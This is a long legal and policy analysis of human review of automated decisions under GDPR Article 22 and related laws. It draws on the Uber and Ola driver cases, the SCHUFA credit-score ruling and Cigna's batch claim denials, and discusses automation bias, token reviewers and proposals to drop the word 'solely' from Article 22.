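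Lazcoz and de Hert accept much of the criticism. They say that human intervention does not solve every problem, and doubt that it can make up for a flawed machine. They also cite Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia's warning that staff are unlikely to review a decision properly when doing so takes more effort than the decision seems to justify. But they see poor review as a reason to redesign the review process, and to stop the data processing if redesign fails and no exception applies.

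On this reading, Article 22 is less of a loophole than Green suggests, because ineffective reviewers don't protect the controller legally. Lazcoz and de Hert also want controllers to share what they learn with the systems' developers. For example, a benefits office whose caseworkers can't spot a certain kind of error would report this to the developer, which could then change the software for every office that uses it.

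Both proposals require evidence that review works, but they differ in who judges the evidence and whether the system can be used in the meantime. Under Lazcoz and de Hert's trial-and-error approach, the controller mainly assesses itself, and mistakes harm claimants while it tries different arrangements. Green's proposal would keep the system out of use until the evidence was good enough, which could delay a system that would have helped claimants.

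Green would also reject some systems as unjust to use, even if reviewers caught every error. Article 22 gives no grounds for rejecting a system where a human has a meaningful part in the decision, so any objection would have to rest on another rule.

The experiments support Green's view on the burden of proof. When reviewers fail this often, a controller has little reason to assume that its own are better unless it has tested them. But the Allegheny study suggests that Lazcoz and de Hert are right to try redesign before giving up. A controller could do both by running the experiments Green proposes as part of its impact assessment, although the GDPR doesn't expressly require them.

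### Four conditions for effective oversight

To redesign a review, a controller needs to know why it failed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, developed the four conditions that the EDPS adopted. They start from the idea that oversight is mainly there to reduce risks, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if all four hold:

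- **Causal power.** The person's intervention makes a real difference. A stop button that doesn't work gives them no such power, and a Polish adviser whose manager prohibits changes has little of it.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. They need not know everything about the system.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide what to do and carry it out. Someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose this ability if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
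- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who puts the company's interests before fairness may not want to correct a discriminatory recommendation.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. Suppose a caseworker approves a wrong refusal because the office allows only 20 seconds per file. The caseworker had no chance to learn what was wrong, so the office can't fairly blame them or call the review effective.

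The conditions are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. An office can check causal power fairly easily by finding out whether its caseworkers may change a proposal and whether the change takes effect. Epistemic access is much harder to check because it includes the ability in doubt, recognising a wrong output, and the office still has to test its caseworkers for that. The conditions also concern reducing risk, and a reviewer could meet all four without ever hearing from Marta.

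Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on oversight mixed, and give an example of a design that has worked. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, limiting people to the set made the decisions more accurate. If a benefits office used this design, however, every case with only one answer would be a solely automated decision under Article 22, so the office would need an exception.

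### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the rule will do much to reduce automation bias.

The duty concerning reviewers' awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, although many causes of the bias are outside its control. Psychological research attributes the bias to the individual, their motivation and the organisation they work in, as well as to the system's design. A company that develops software for a benefits office can put a warning on the screen, but it can't hire more caseworkers or stop a manager from discouraging overrides. The office, as the deployer, could do both, but the duty does not extend to deployers.

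Awareness of bias may also have little effect. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic models could lead them to discriminate, but followed them as often as the fair ones. This is not a direct test of Article 14, because the professionals were warned about the models' bias rather than their own tendency to rely on the models. But the studies in which automation bias persisted despite training and instructions also suggest that awareness has little effect.

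Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that overseers relied too much on a system, an authority has to show that they accepted outputs they should have rejected, and for many decisions nobody can say for certain what the right outcome was. A provider can also point to a warning in its manual. An authority could use test files with known errors, but these would show how caseworkers perform at one office, and the provider could blame that office's workload.

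The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission estimated at 5–15% of those on the market. A system does not count as high-risk just because its design encourages people to rely too much on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore ask whether the law should regulate automation bias as a risk in its own right, rather than just require awareness of it.

In the meantime, they propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. A standard could then require providers to test whether a warning reduces the number of wrong outputs that users accept. Deployers would need their own measures. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that automation bias decreases when people have to answer to others for their decisions. A benefits office could apply this by regularly asking caseworkers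 to justify a sample of their decisions, including those where they agreed with the algorithm.

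## Does a human reviewer remove the right to contest?

Under the GDPR, a human reviewer can remove the right to contest. Suppose Marta had applied for her credit card at a second bank, where an employee examines every application before the answer goes out. The employee sees the default, overlooks that it belongs to somebody else, and refuses her. Although this bank took more care than the first, Marta has fewer rights against it, because a human had a meaningful part in the decision before it took effect. Article 22 therefore doesn't apply, and she cannot use paragraph 3 to demand that another human intervene, give her side or contest the refusal.

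Marta also loses her clearest right to an explanation. The GDPR requires meaningful information about the logic involved in the automated decisions covered by Article 22, a duty the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The GDPR adds "at least in those cases", so a lawyer could argue that the duty extends further, but Marta would have to win that argument before the bank had to give her that information.

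If a human reviewer removes the right to contest, the person affected keeps the rights that do not depend on automation, such as having false data corrected and complaining to the data protection authority. But losing the right to contest matters more at a private bank, which, unlike a benefits office, may have no appeals process.

A human reviewer doesn't have to contribute much for a decision to stop counting as solely automated. Zwenne (2022) quotes the Article 29 Working Party's guidance that when software produces what is in effect a recommendation, the decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account in the final decision. An employee could do this conscientiously and still follow the software nearly every time.

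### A weak review can be worse than none

Data subjects would gain from exchanging the right to contest for prior review if the review caught most errors. Suppose a bank's system proposes 1,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong (all numbers here are invented). With no prior review, 20% of the people wrongly refused contest the decision, and 80% of those succeed, so the bank corrects 16 errors. If the bank adds a meaningful prior review, it no longer has to offer the right to contest. The table compares weak reviewers, who catch 15 of the 100 errors, with strong ones, who catch 60.

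| Arrangement | Errors caught before the decision | Errors corrected after a contest | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right to contest, no prior review | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Weak prior review only | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Strong prior review only | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Weak prior review and right to contest | 15 | 14 | 71 |
| Strong prior review and right to contest | 60 | 6 | 34 |

Applicants do slightly worse with the weak reviewers than with no reviewers. In this example, prior review has to catch more than 16 errors to make up for removing the right to contest. The last two rows are probably a little optimistic, since an employee handling a complaint may hesitate to overrule a colleague who has already reviewed the case.

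The main protection against this problem is the requirement that human involvement be meaningful, which comes from the Working Party's guidelines, not the wording of Article 22. If a court finds the review too weak to count, the decision is treated as solely automated and the data subject's Article 22 rights apply. The protection therefore depends largely on how much evidence of a real review the court demands.

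### What the Amsterdam courts asked of Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought several cases on this point in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In the first, the district court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate drivers wrongly accused of fraudulent activity* (2021). The drivers argued that Uber had accused them of fraud because of mistaken information from its technology and had not given them proper evidence. But the court ruled by default because Uber did not appear, so nobody examined what Uber's staff had done.

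Uber did defend itself in a second case, which the same court decided in March 2021. Uber explained that its software only flagged possible fraud. Employees in a specialist team then investigated, and at least two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court accepted this as human intervention. Software alone had imposed the temporary blocks that preceded the closures, but the court did not think these had a lasting enough effect to fall under Article 22.

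Ola was less successful in a judgment on the same day. Its system deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid, and no employee took part. The court held that these deductions were solely automated decisions, and that Ola had to tell drivers the main criteria and how they had affected the outcome. Drivers could therefore demand this explanation when Ola deducted part of a fare, but not when they lost their Uber account.

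In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a stricter view, holding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber therefore had to explain how it had reached its decisions. It did not do so to the district court's satisfaction, and that October the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to dismissed drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*, 2023).

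The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted to know what the employees had added to the software's findings. The Court of Appeal's approach is better for data subjects, who have no access to the company's records and can't show that a review was only a formality. It also means that a company gains much less from having a nominal reviewer. A company can still avoid Article 22 by employing people to check the software's work, but it has to be able to show that they do.

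This only partly closes the gap. If Uber had proved that two well-informed employees studied each file, the drivers would have had no right under Article 22 to contest the resulting decisions, even if the employees had made a mistake. The drivers also waited two years for the appeal ruling.

### When a score counts as the decision

Sometimes a human does review the case carefully but has little to work with except a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their obligations and sells the results to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, who then asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because its customers chose whether to lend.

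A lender in this position can reply that one of its employees made the decision and that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but it claims to have decided nothing, so the applicant has nobody to ask for an explanation of the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. As Rijo (2026) puts it in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a business "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the referring German court's finding that a bank refused almost every consumer loan applicant with an insufficient score. If the score is the decision, it is automated because no human took part in calculating it, even if an employee signs the later refusal.

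The agency then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). It usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it has to rely on their explicit consent or on a law. If an exception applies, the agency must also give people the safeguards that come with it.

Authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to similar systems. Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a court in Berlin upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

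One difficulty with the ruling is that "strongly" is vague. A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, but the Court set no percentage. If a lender refuses 70% of these applicants, the score may have changed the outcome for many of them without being decisive for most. A high refusal rate can also have an innocent explanation, because careful employees might find that nearly all low scorers are bad risks. This ambiguity helps the person refused, who can point to a pattern of outcomes without having to prove what an employee was thinking.

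The remedy may also be incomplete. If Marta persuades an agency that it has confused her with somebody else, the agency can correct her score, but it can't issue a credit card. She has to go back to the bank and hope it reconsiders her application.

It is also uncertain how far the ruling helps when one organisation both runs the algorithm and takes the decision, as Marta's benefits office does. Her lawyer could argue that the algorithm's proposal is already the decision if caseworkers draw strongly on it. The office could reply that the Court was worried about two organisations passing an applicant back and forth, and that the ordinary test of meaningful involvement is enough here. Under that test, the caseworker's honest but unsuccessful review would still defeat her claim.

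### The €825 million fine

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerned the opposite situation, in which the regulator found no reviewer. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 and made the decision public four days later. The European Data Protection Board's October summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports the authority's findings that Uber had broken the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them.

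The case covered events between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority CNIL, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

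Uber denies part of this. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by Sterling, reports the company's claim that its policies included human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and all the drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

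Whatever happens on appeal, the authority took a stricter view of temporary blocks than the Amsterdam district court had in 2021. According to CNIL's statement, a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money through the platform. The stricter view is more convincing, at least for people who depend on the income, because a block of a few days can leave them unable to pay the rent.

The case also shows that a prohibition can work without each victim having to contest a decision. It began when 171 French drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The organisation went to CNIL, which passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber has its headquarters there. The finding covers the practice as a whole, including drivers who never complained. But it came at least four years after the events, and the fine does not compensate anybody. PersonalData.io, a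 Swiss group that had helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

The decision is less informative about weak reviewers, because the authority found no reviewer whose work it had to judge. The authority's draft guidance of March 2025 is more useful. PPC Land reports that the draft requires human assessors to have real power to overrule an algorithm and to use that power when there is reason to.

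A fine of this size, about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, gives other companies a strong incentive to have employees approve what their software proposes. If those employees review the proposals well, drivers will face fewer wrongful deactivations. But a human will have decided the ones that remain, so Article 22 will give drivers no right to contest them.

### Laws that draw the line elsewhere

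Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a human reviewer does not remove the right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

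Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the right still applies when a human reviews the decision. Marta could learn that software had marked her application for refusal and that the caseworker had relied on the salary in her file. She would then know what to dispute, but Article 86 contains no right to a new decision, so she would need another law to dispute it. She also probably won't be able to use Article 86 before December 2027, when the main rules on systems like the office's begin to apply.

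Rijo reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The new articles generally allow significant automated decisions but keep tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. The controller must tell people about any significant automated decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

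The Act still applies these safeguards only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and the government may specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. But a British bank has less reason than an EU bank to add a token human reviewer. In the EU, a reviewer can let the bank avoid both a prohibition on automating the decision and a set of safeguards. In Britain, the bank may usually automate the decision anyway, so a reviewer would only spare it the duty to listen to complaints afterwards. The drawback is that fewer applicants will have a human look at their case before the refusal.

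California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Consumers receive a notice before a business uses the technology, and can ask how it reached a decision about them. They can also opt out, and the business must then decide without it.

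A Californian business does not have to offer an opt-out if it offers a human appeal. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to overturn the decision. The consumer must be able to submit supporting information. This is close to review on request under the GDPR, but a European controller needs an exception to the GDPR's prohibition before it may automate the decision.

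California's rules have the same weakness as Article 22. They apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business avoids them if a qualified person analyses the output and can change the decision. Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, but the regulator dropped this category. The rules don't bind public bodies, and much of a bank's customer data is exempt because a federal financial privacy law already covers it.

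Lawmakers can require human involvement without cancelling the right to contest, as two recent EU directives do. The Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing. An applicant can ask the lender for an explanation, express a point of view and request a review. Under credit law, Marta could therefore challenge the careful second bank's decision after all.

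The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further for drivers. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can also demand an explanation and a review of a decision that an automated system took or supported. Uber would therefore need a human to decide whether to deactivate a driver, and would still have to answer the driver's objection afterwards.

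| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | Do the rights survive a meaningful prior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated | Human intervention, a hearing and a contest | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on output from most Annex III systems | An explanation | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention, a hearing and a contest | No |
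| California's rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | An explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation, a hearing and a review | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive | Taken or supported by an automated system | An explanation and a review | Yes |

### The proposed new wording of Article 22

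The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would also amend Article 22 as part of a package to simplify several digital laws. PPC Land describes the new Article 22 as replacing an individual right with a set of conditions under which controllers may automate decisions. Under the proposed text, a controller may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision.

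On the Working Party's narrow reading of "necessary", a bank that could have a human decide instead often cannot rely on the contract exception. With that addition, a bank could rely on it to automate credit card decisions even though its staff are able to make them. The safeguards in paragraph 3 would remain, so customers could still contest the results.

PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposal. Uber could have argued more easily that automated deactivation was necessary for its contracts with drivers. It would still have had to offer them human intervention and a way to contest the decision, and the proposal would not have excused a failure to inform them.

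The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have rejected the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, found that an early compromise text appeared to have removed the Commission's changes to Article 22, and welcomed this. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports, and mentions no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the deletion having survived but doesn't prove it, because the Council's text is 179 pages long (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*) and White may not have covered every change.

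Germany, Austria and Estonia opposed the Council's position in the vote, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany's reasons included the rules on cookies and the lack of an assessment of the changes' effects.

The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to decide in February 2027. It can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that, and any line may still change. The current Article 22 applies until they agree.

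None of this would help the customer of the careful bank. Both the Commission's wording and the existing article cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and her problem arises because the bank involves a human reviewer. The dispute over the wording is about how easily a controller may decide without one.

### Should the law drop the word "solely"?

Critics have proposed removing the word "solely" from Article 22, or at least reducing its importance. Noto La Diega wanted the article to apply unless a human clearly takes the final decision, and Lazcoz and de Hert support extending the rights to information to decisions with human involvement. The case for change is that relatively few important decisions are solely automated. Francesca Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) examined systems that public authorities use in migration and asylum, and found that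 they often assist officials without replacing them. The German asylum office, for instance, uses software to help identify an applicant's dialect. An official decides the claim, but a wrong result can make a truthful applicant seem dishonest.

The word "solely" in Article 22 limits both the prohibition in paragraph 1 and the rights that follow from an automated decision, two functions that commentators sometimes conflate. Removing it from the prohibition would be a mistake. An office whose caseworkers consulted a risk score would then need a contract exception, a special law or the claimant's consent, just like an office with no caseworkers. Controllers would have much less reason to employ reviewers, because even excellent reviewers would not exempt a decision from the prohibition.

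Removing the word from the rights avoids this problem. A bank could still escape the prohibition by providing meaningful prior review, but an applicant it refused could ask for an explanation and contest the result. In the earlier example, weak prior review with a right to contest left 71 wrong refusals, compared with 85 without the right. The Consumer Credit and Platform Work Directives already follow this model in their own fields.

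The main objection is the cost of reviewing complaints from people whom the bank rightly refused. If 20% of all refused applicants contest, the bank in the example, without prior review, has to carry out 200 reviews to correct 16 errors, or about 12 reviews per correction. With strong prior review, it carries out 188 to correct about six, or roughly 29 per correction. The better the first reviewer is, the more reviews each additional correction takes. This is a reason to limit the right to significant decisions, as Article 22 already does, and perhaps to let a controller respond briefly to a complaint that contains nothing new, but it is a poor reason to refuse a hearing to someone with proof of mistaken identity.

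A law without "solely" also needs some other limit. Almost every office uses software, and nobody should gain a special right to contest a decision just because a caseworker added up an income in a spreadsheet. Legislators could limit the right to cases where the system evaluated the person, or where its output materially influenced the result. Both phrases would also lead to disputes, but those disputes would matter less if the prohibition stayed unchanged.

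The other proposal is to grade decisions by how far automation shapes them. Palmiotto would supplement the legal definitions with a taxonomy of the ways automated systems contribute to decisions, so that lawyers can identify which fundamental rights are at stake in each. This suits the dialect software better than asking whether the whole asylum decision was automated, because the applicant mainly needs a chance to challenge one piece of evidence. The rules on evidence in asylum cases may be more useful for that than data protection law.

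Under French administrative law, when a public body bases an individual decision wholly or partly on an algorithm, the person can ask how far and in what way the algorithm contributed. The person keeps this right even if an official took part in the decision. The body must also disclose the data it used and the parameters it applied to the case.

Grading a system's influence on decisions becomes harder when people's rights depend on the grade. The obvious measure, how often reviewers follow the system, can miss that influence. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often went against the model, but its bias still affected whom they chose. Grading by agreement would have classed those decisions as harmless. A better measure would compare the outcomes with those that reviewers reach without the system, but few controllers know what those are.

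Legislators could instead grade the legal requirements by what the system does, because an outsider can check this. It is easy to distinguish a program that retrieves a payslip from one that scores an applicant or one that proposes a refusal. The law might require an explanation once a system scores people, and add a right to contest once it proposes an outcome. This approach would miss some cases, because a score alone can influence an employee as much as an explicit proposal. Controllers could also redesign their screens to qualify for a lower grade, for example by showing a red number instead of the word "refuse".

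For most significant decisions, the simpler change is therefore better. It would keep the prohibition limited to "solely" automated decisions, but let people demand an explanation and contest the result whenever an automated assessment of them materially influenced it. Marta could then send the second bank her proof of identity and ask it to look again, without needing to find out what its employee had thought about before refusing her.

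## How else can the two purposes conflict?

Even if the law let Marta contest the second bank's decision, somebody at the bank would have to be willing to change it. Their willingness depends partly on how the bank treats its reviewers. Some measures that help a controller answer for its decisions make its staff less willing or less able to help people who complain. These conflicts arise over blame, the meaning of a signature, the reviewer's loyalty to the employer, and exceptions to the rules.

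### Who takes the blame?

To show that humans review its decisions, Marta's benefits office records which caseworker confirmed each of the algorithm's proposals. If a refusal turns out to be wrong, the office can identify the caseworker who confirmed it, reprimand them, apologise to the claimant and leave its software unchanged.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern in which the person nearest to an automated system is blamed when it fails, although they had little control over it, and the system keeps its reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

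Elish's main examples are accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and part of the core melted. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators relied instead on misleading readings from another tank. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

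In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver, who may have been watching a television programme at the time, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The case raises the question of whether anyone can reliably watch a machine for hours and then take over in a sudden emergency, though Elish doesn't claim that operators in such cases are blameless.

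Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the cause before the press reported it. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. A wrongly refused benefit rarely makes the news, so these cases show how blame can move to an operator, but not how often this happens in offices. They also concern public perceptions of blame more than legal liability.

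Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, gives an example closer to an administrative decision. Police use algorithms to analyse airline passenger records and social media data, and then decide whom to search at the border. An officer can in theory ignore the algorithm's suggestion, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely in practice, partly because police forces use the searches to check whether the system is targeting the right people. The officers are still personally liable for mistakes, while the software's developers are not. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the work, so this account is weaker evidence than a study of actual searches would be.

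Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is automated except for a person who rubber-stamps the results, and proposes seven criteria for recognising it. Four resemble the tests that data protection authorities use: whether the person has enough time, suitable qualifications, all the relevant information, and authority that they regularly use. The rest concern the person's position at work:

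- how much support they receive for demanding or disturbing tasks
- whether they have to adapt to the system, or its designers have adapted it to them
- how much legal liability they carry if something goes wrong.

The liability criterion addresses blame most directly. The more liability an organisation places on a reviewer with little control, the more likely the reviewer's real job is to take the blame. The requirement that reviewers use their authority regularly is less reliable, since frequent overrides can make decisions worse.

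Fear of blame also gives a reviewer a reason to follow the system when the next person complains. Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) found that Kentucky judges granted more lenient bail in borderline cases when an algorithm recommended it. They probably did so because the recommendation protected them from blame if the defendant offended again. A caseworker who confirms a refusal has similar protection, and loses it by making an exception for Marta.

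The GDPR holds the controller responsible, and the EDPS warns organisations not to add a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. But neither stops an employer from disciplining the caseworker.

Aviation handles this better, and Wagner recommends its approach as a model. An EU regulation on reporting incidents in civil aviation calls for a "just culture", in which employers should not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but need not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. A benefits office with this policy could discipline a caseworker who had plenty of time and never opened a file, but not one who missed an error for lack of time.

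### What does a signature prove?

Accountability usually requires someone to sign a decision. The signature suggests to the person who receives the decision that a qualified human has considered the case. If nobody has, the signature hides the lack of review, which is one of the best grounds for challenging the decision.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a letter in early 2022 from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test because it was not "medically necessary". A medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the letter. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the medical director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

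Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of conditions for which the company considered the treatment necessary. Former employees said that if it was not, Cigna's doctors signed off the denial in a batch with others, without seeing the patient's records. Internal documents showed that the doctors signed off more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

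Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid. If 5% of those patients appealed, about 890 claims would be reviewed again and nearly 17,000 denials would stand.

This doesn't prove that the signatures discouraged anyone. The bills were typically a few hundred dollars, and former employees said many patients would rather pay than go through an appeal. Van Terheyden's letter had the opposite effect, because its vague wording made him suspect that the medical director had not taken much care. But most patients lack the medical training that let him notice this.

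Cigna disputes much of this account. It describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes, without algorithms or artificial intelligence. The company says it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims. It says the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra because providers in Cigna's network should not bill them. Cigna also says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

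Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. Cigna says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that the letters gave specific reasons and explained how to appeal.

Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters little here, because a fixed rule can determine an outcome as completely as a learning system can. Cigna's better argument is that a doctor can quickly see that a diagnosis is missing from a list. That is true if the list is right and the code is complete. But a doctor who looks only at the code can't notice a patient whose situation the people who wrote the list did not anticipate, and individual review exists largely to find such patients.

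Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025, holding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

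Drozd let the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead because they were legally plausible, but he did not decide how Cigna's doctors had actually worked. A denial can be correct even if the review behind it was worthless, and Drozd dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves because the patients had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money.

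The case also shows that patients can learn little about the review from outside. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), three of the six original plaintiffs could not pursue the allegations about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer had stated that the company did not use it for their insurance claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

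The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that one of the other three left the case on 12 August 2026, so two named plaintiffs remain. They want to represent everyone in the same position, which requires the court's permission. The stipulation, filed later that month, proposed that they argue for this by 29 October, with further briefs until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which the patients could not have obtained through an ordinary appeal. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

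Organisations can give the same misleading impression in their advertising and policy documents. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. In engineering, a control loop carries information from a machine's sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, but in everyday speech, people are "in the loop" if someone keeps them informed. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that its staff control a system when they only receive information about it.

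Wilson and colleagues also point to a legal incentive. The EU's AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew before it became law, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies a reason to say that one did. Wilson and colleagues analyse language and have no data on how often the phrase misleads people. They advise asking what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence there is for it. For PxDx, useful evidence would be the number of proposed denials that doctors stopped, and how many of those they were right to stop.

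Some doctors' signatures deserve respect, because a patient has good reason to take a decision seriously if the doctor has studied the records. Insurers should therefore state in the letter what the doctor did. An insurer could write that software compared two codes, that a doctor confirmed the result without opening the patient's records, and that certain other diagnoses would have led to payment. Cigna says it already tells doctors in its letters that they can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code, but the letters leave out how much of the decision was the medical director's own.

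### Can an employee judge the employer's decision?

Suppose Marta's complaint reaches an employee who can see that she is right. To agree with her, the employee has to record that the bank's system confused two people. A regulator may later ask how many other customers this happened to, and a lawyer may use the record against the bank. Because the bank has to demonstrate compliance, it has a reason to want its files to show sound decisions, which conflicts with Marta's need for someone who looks for mistakes.

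A different Cigna doctor first reviewed Van Terheyden's appeal and upheld the denial because, ProPublica reports, his records did not show a previously documented vitamin D deficiency. But his doctor had used the blood test to document the deficiency. Van Terheyden then requested the external review his plan entitled him to. A doctor from MCMC, which provides independent medical reviews, read his medical record and found the test necessary. Cigna paid the bill, but the external decision came seven months after the test.

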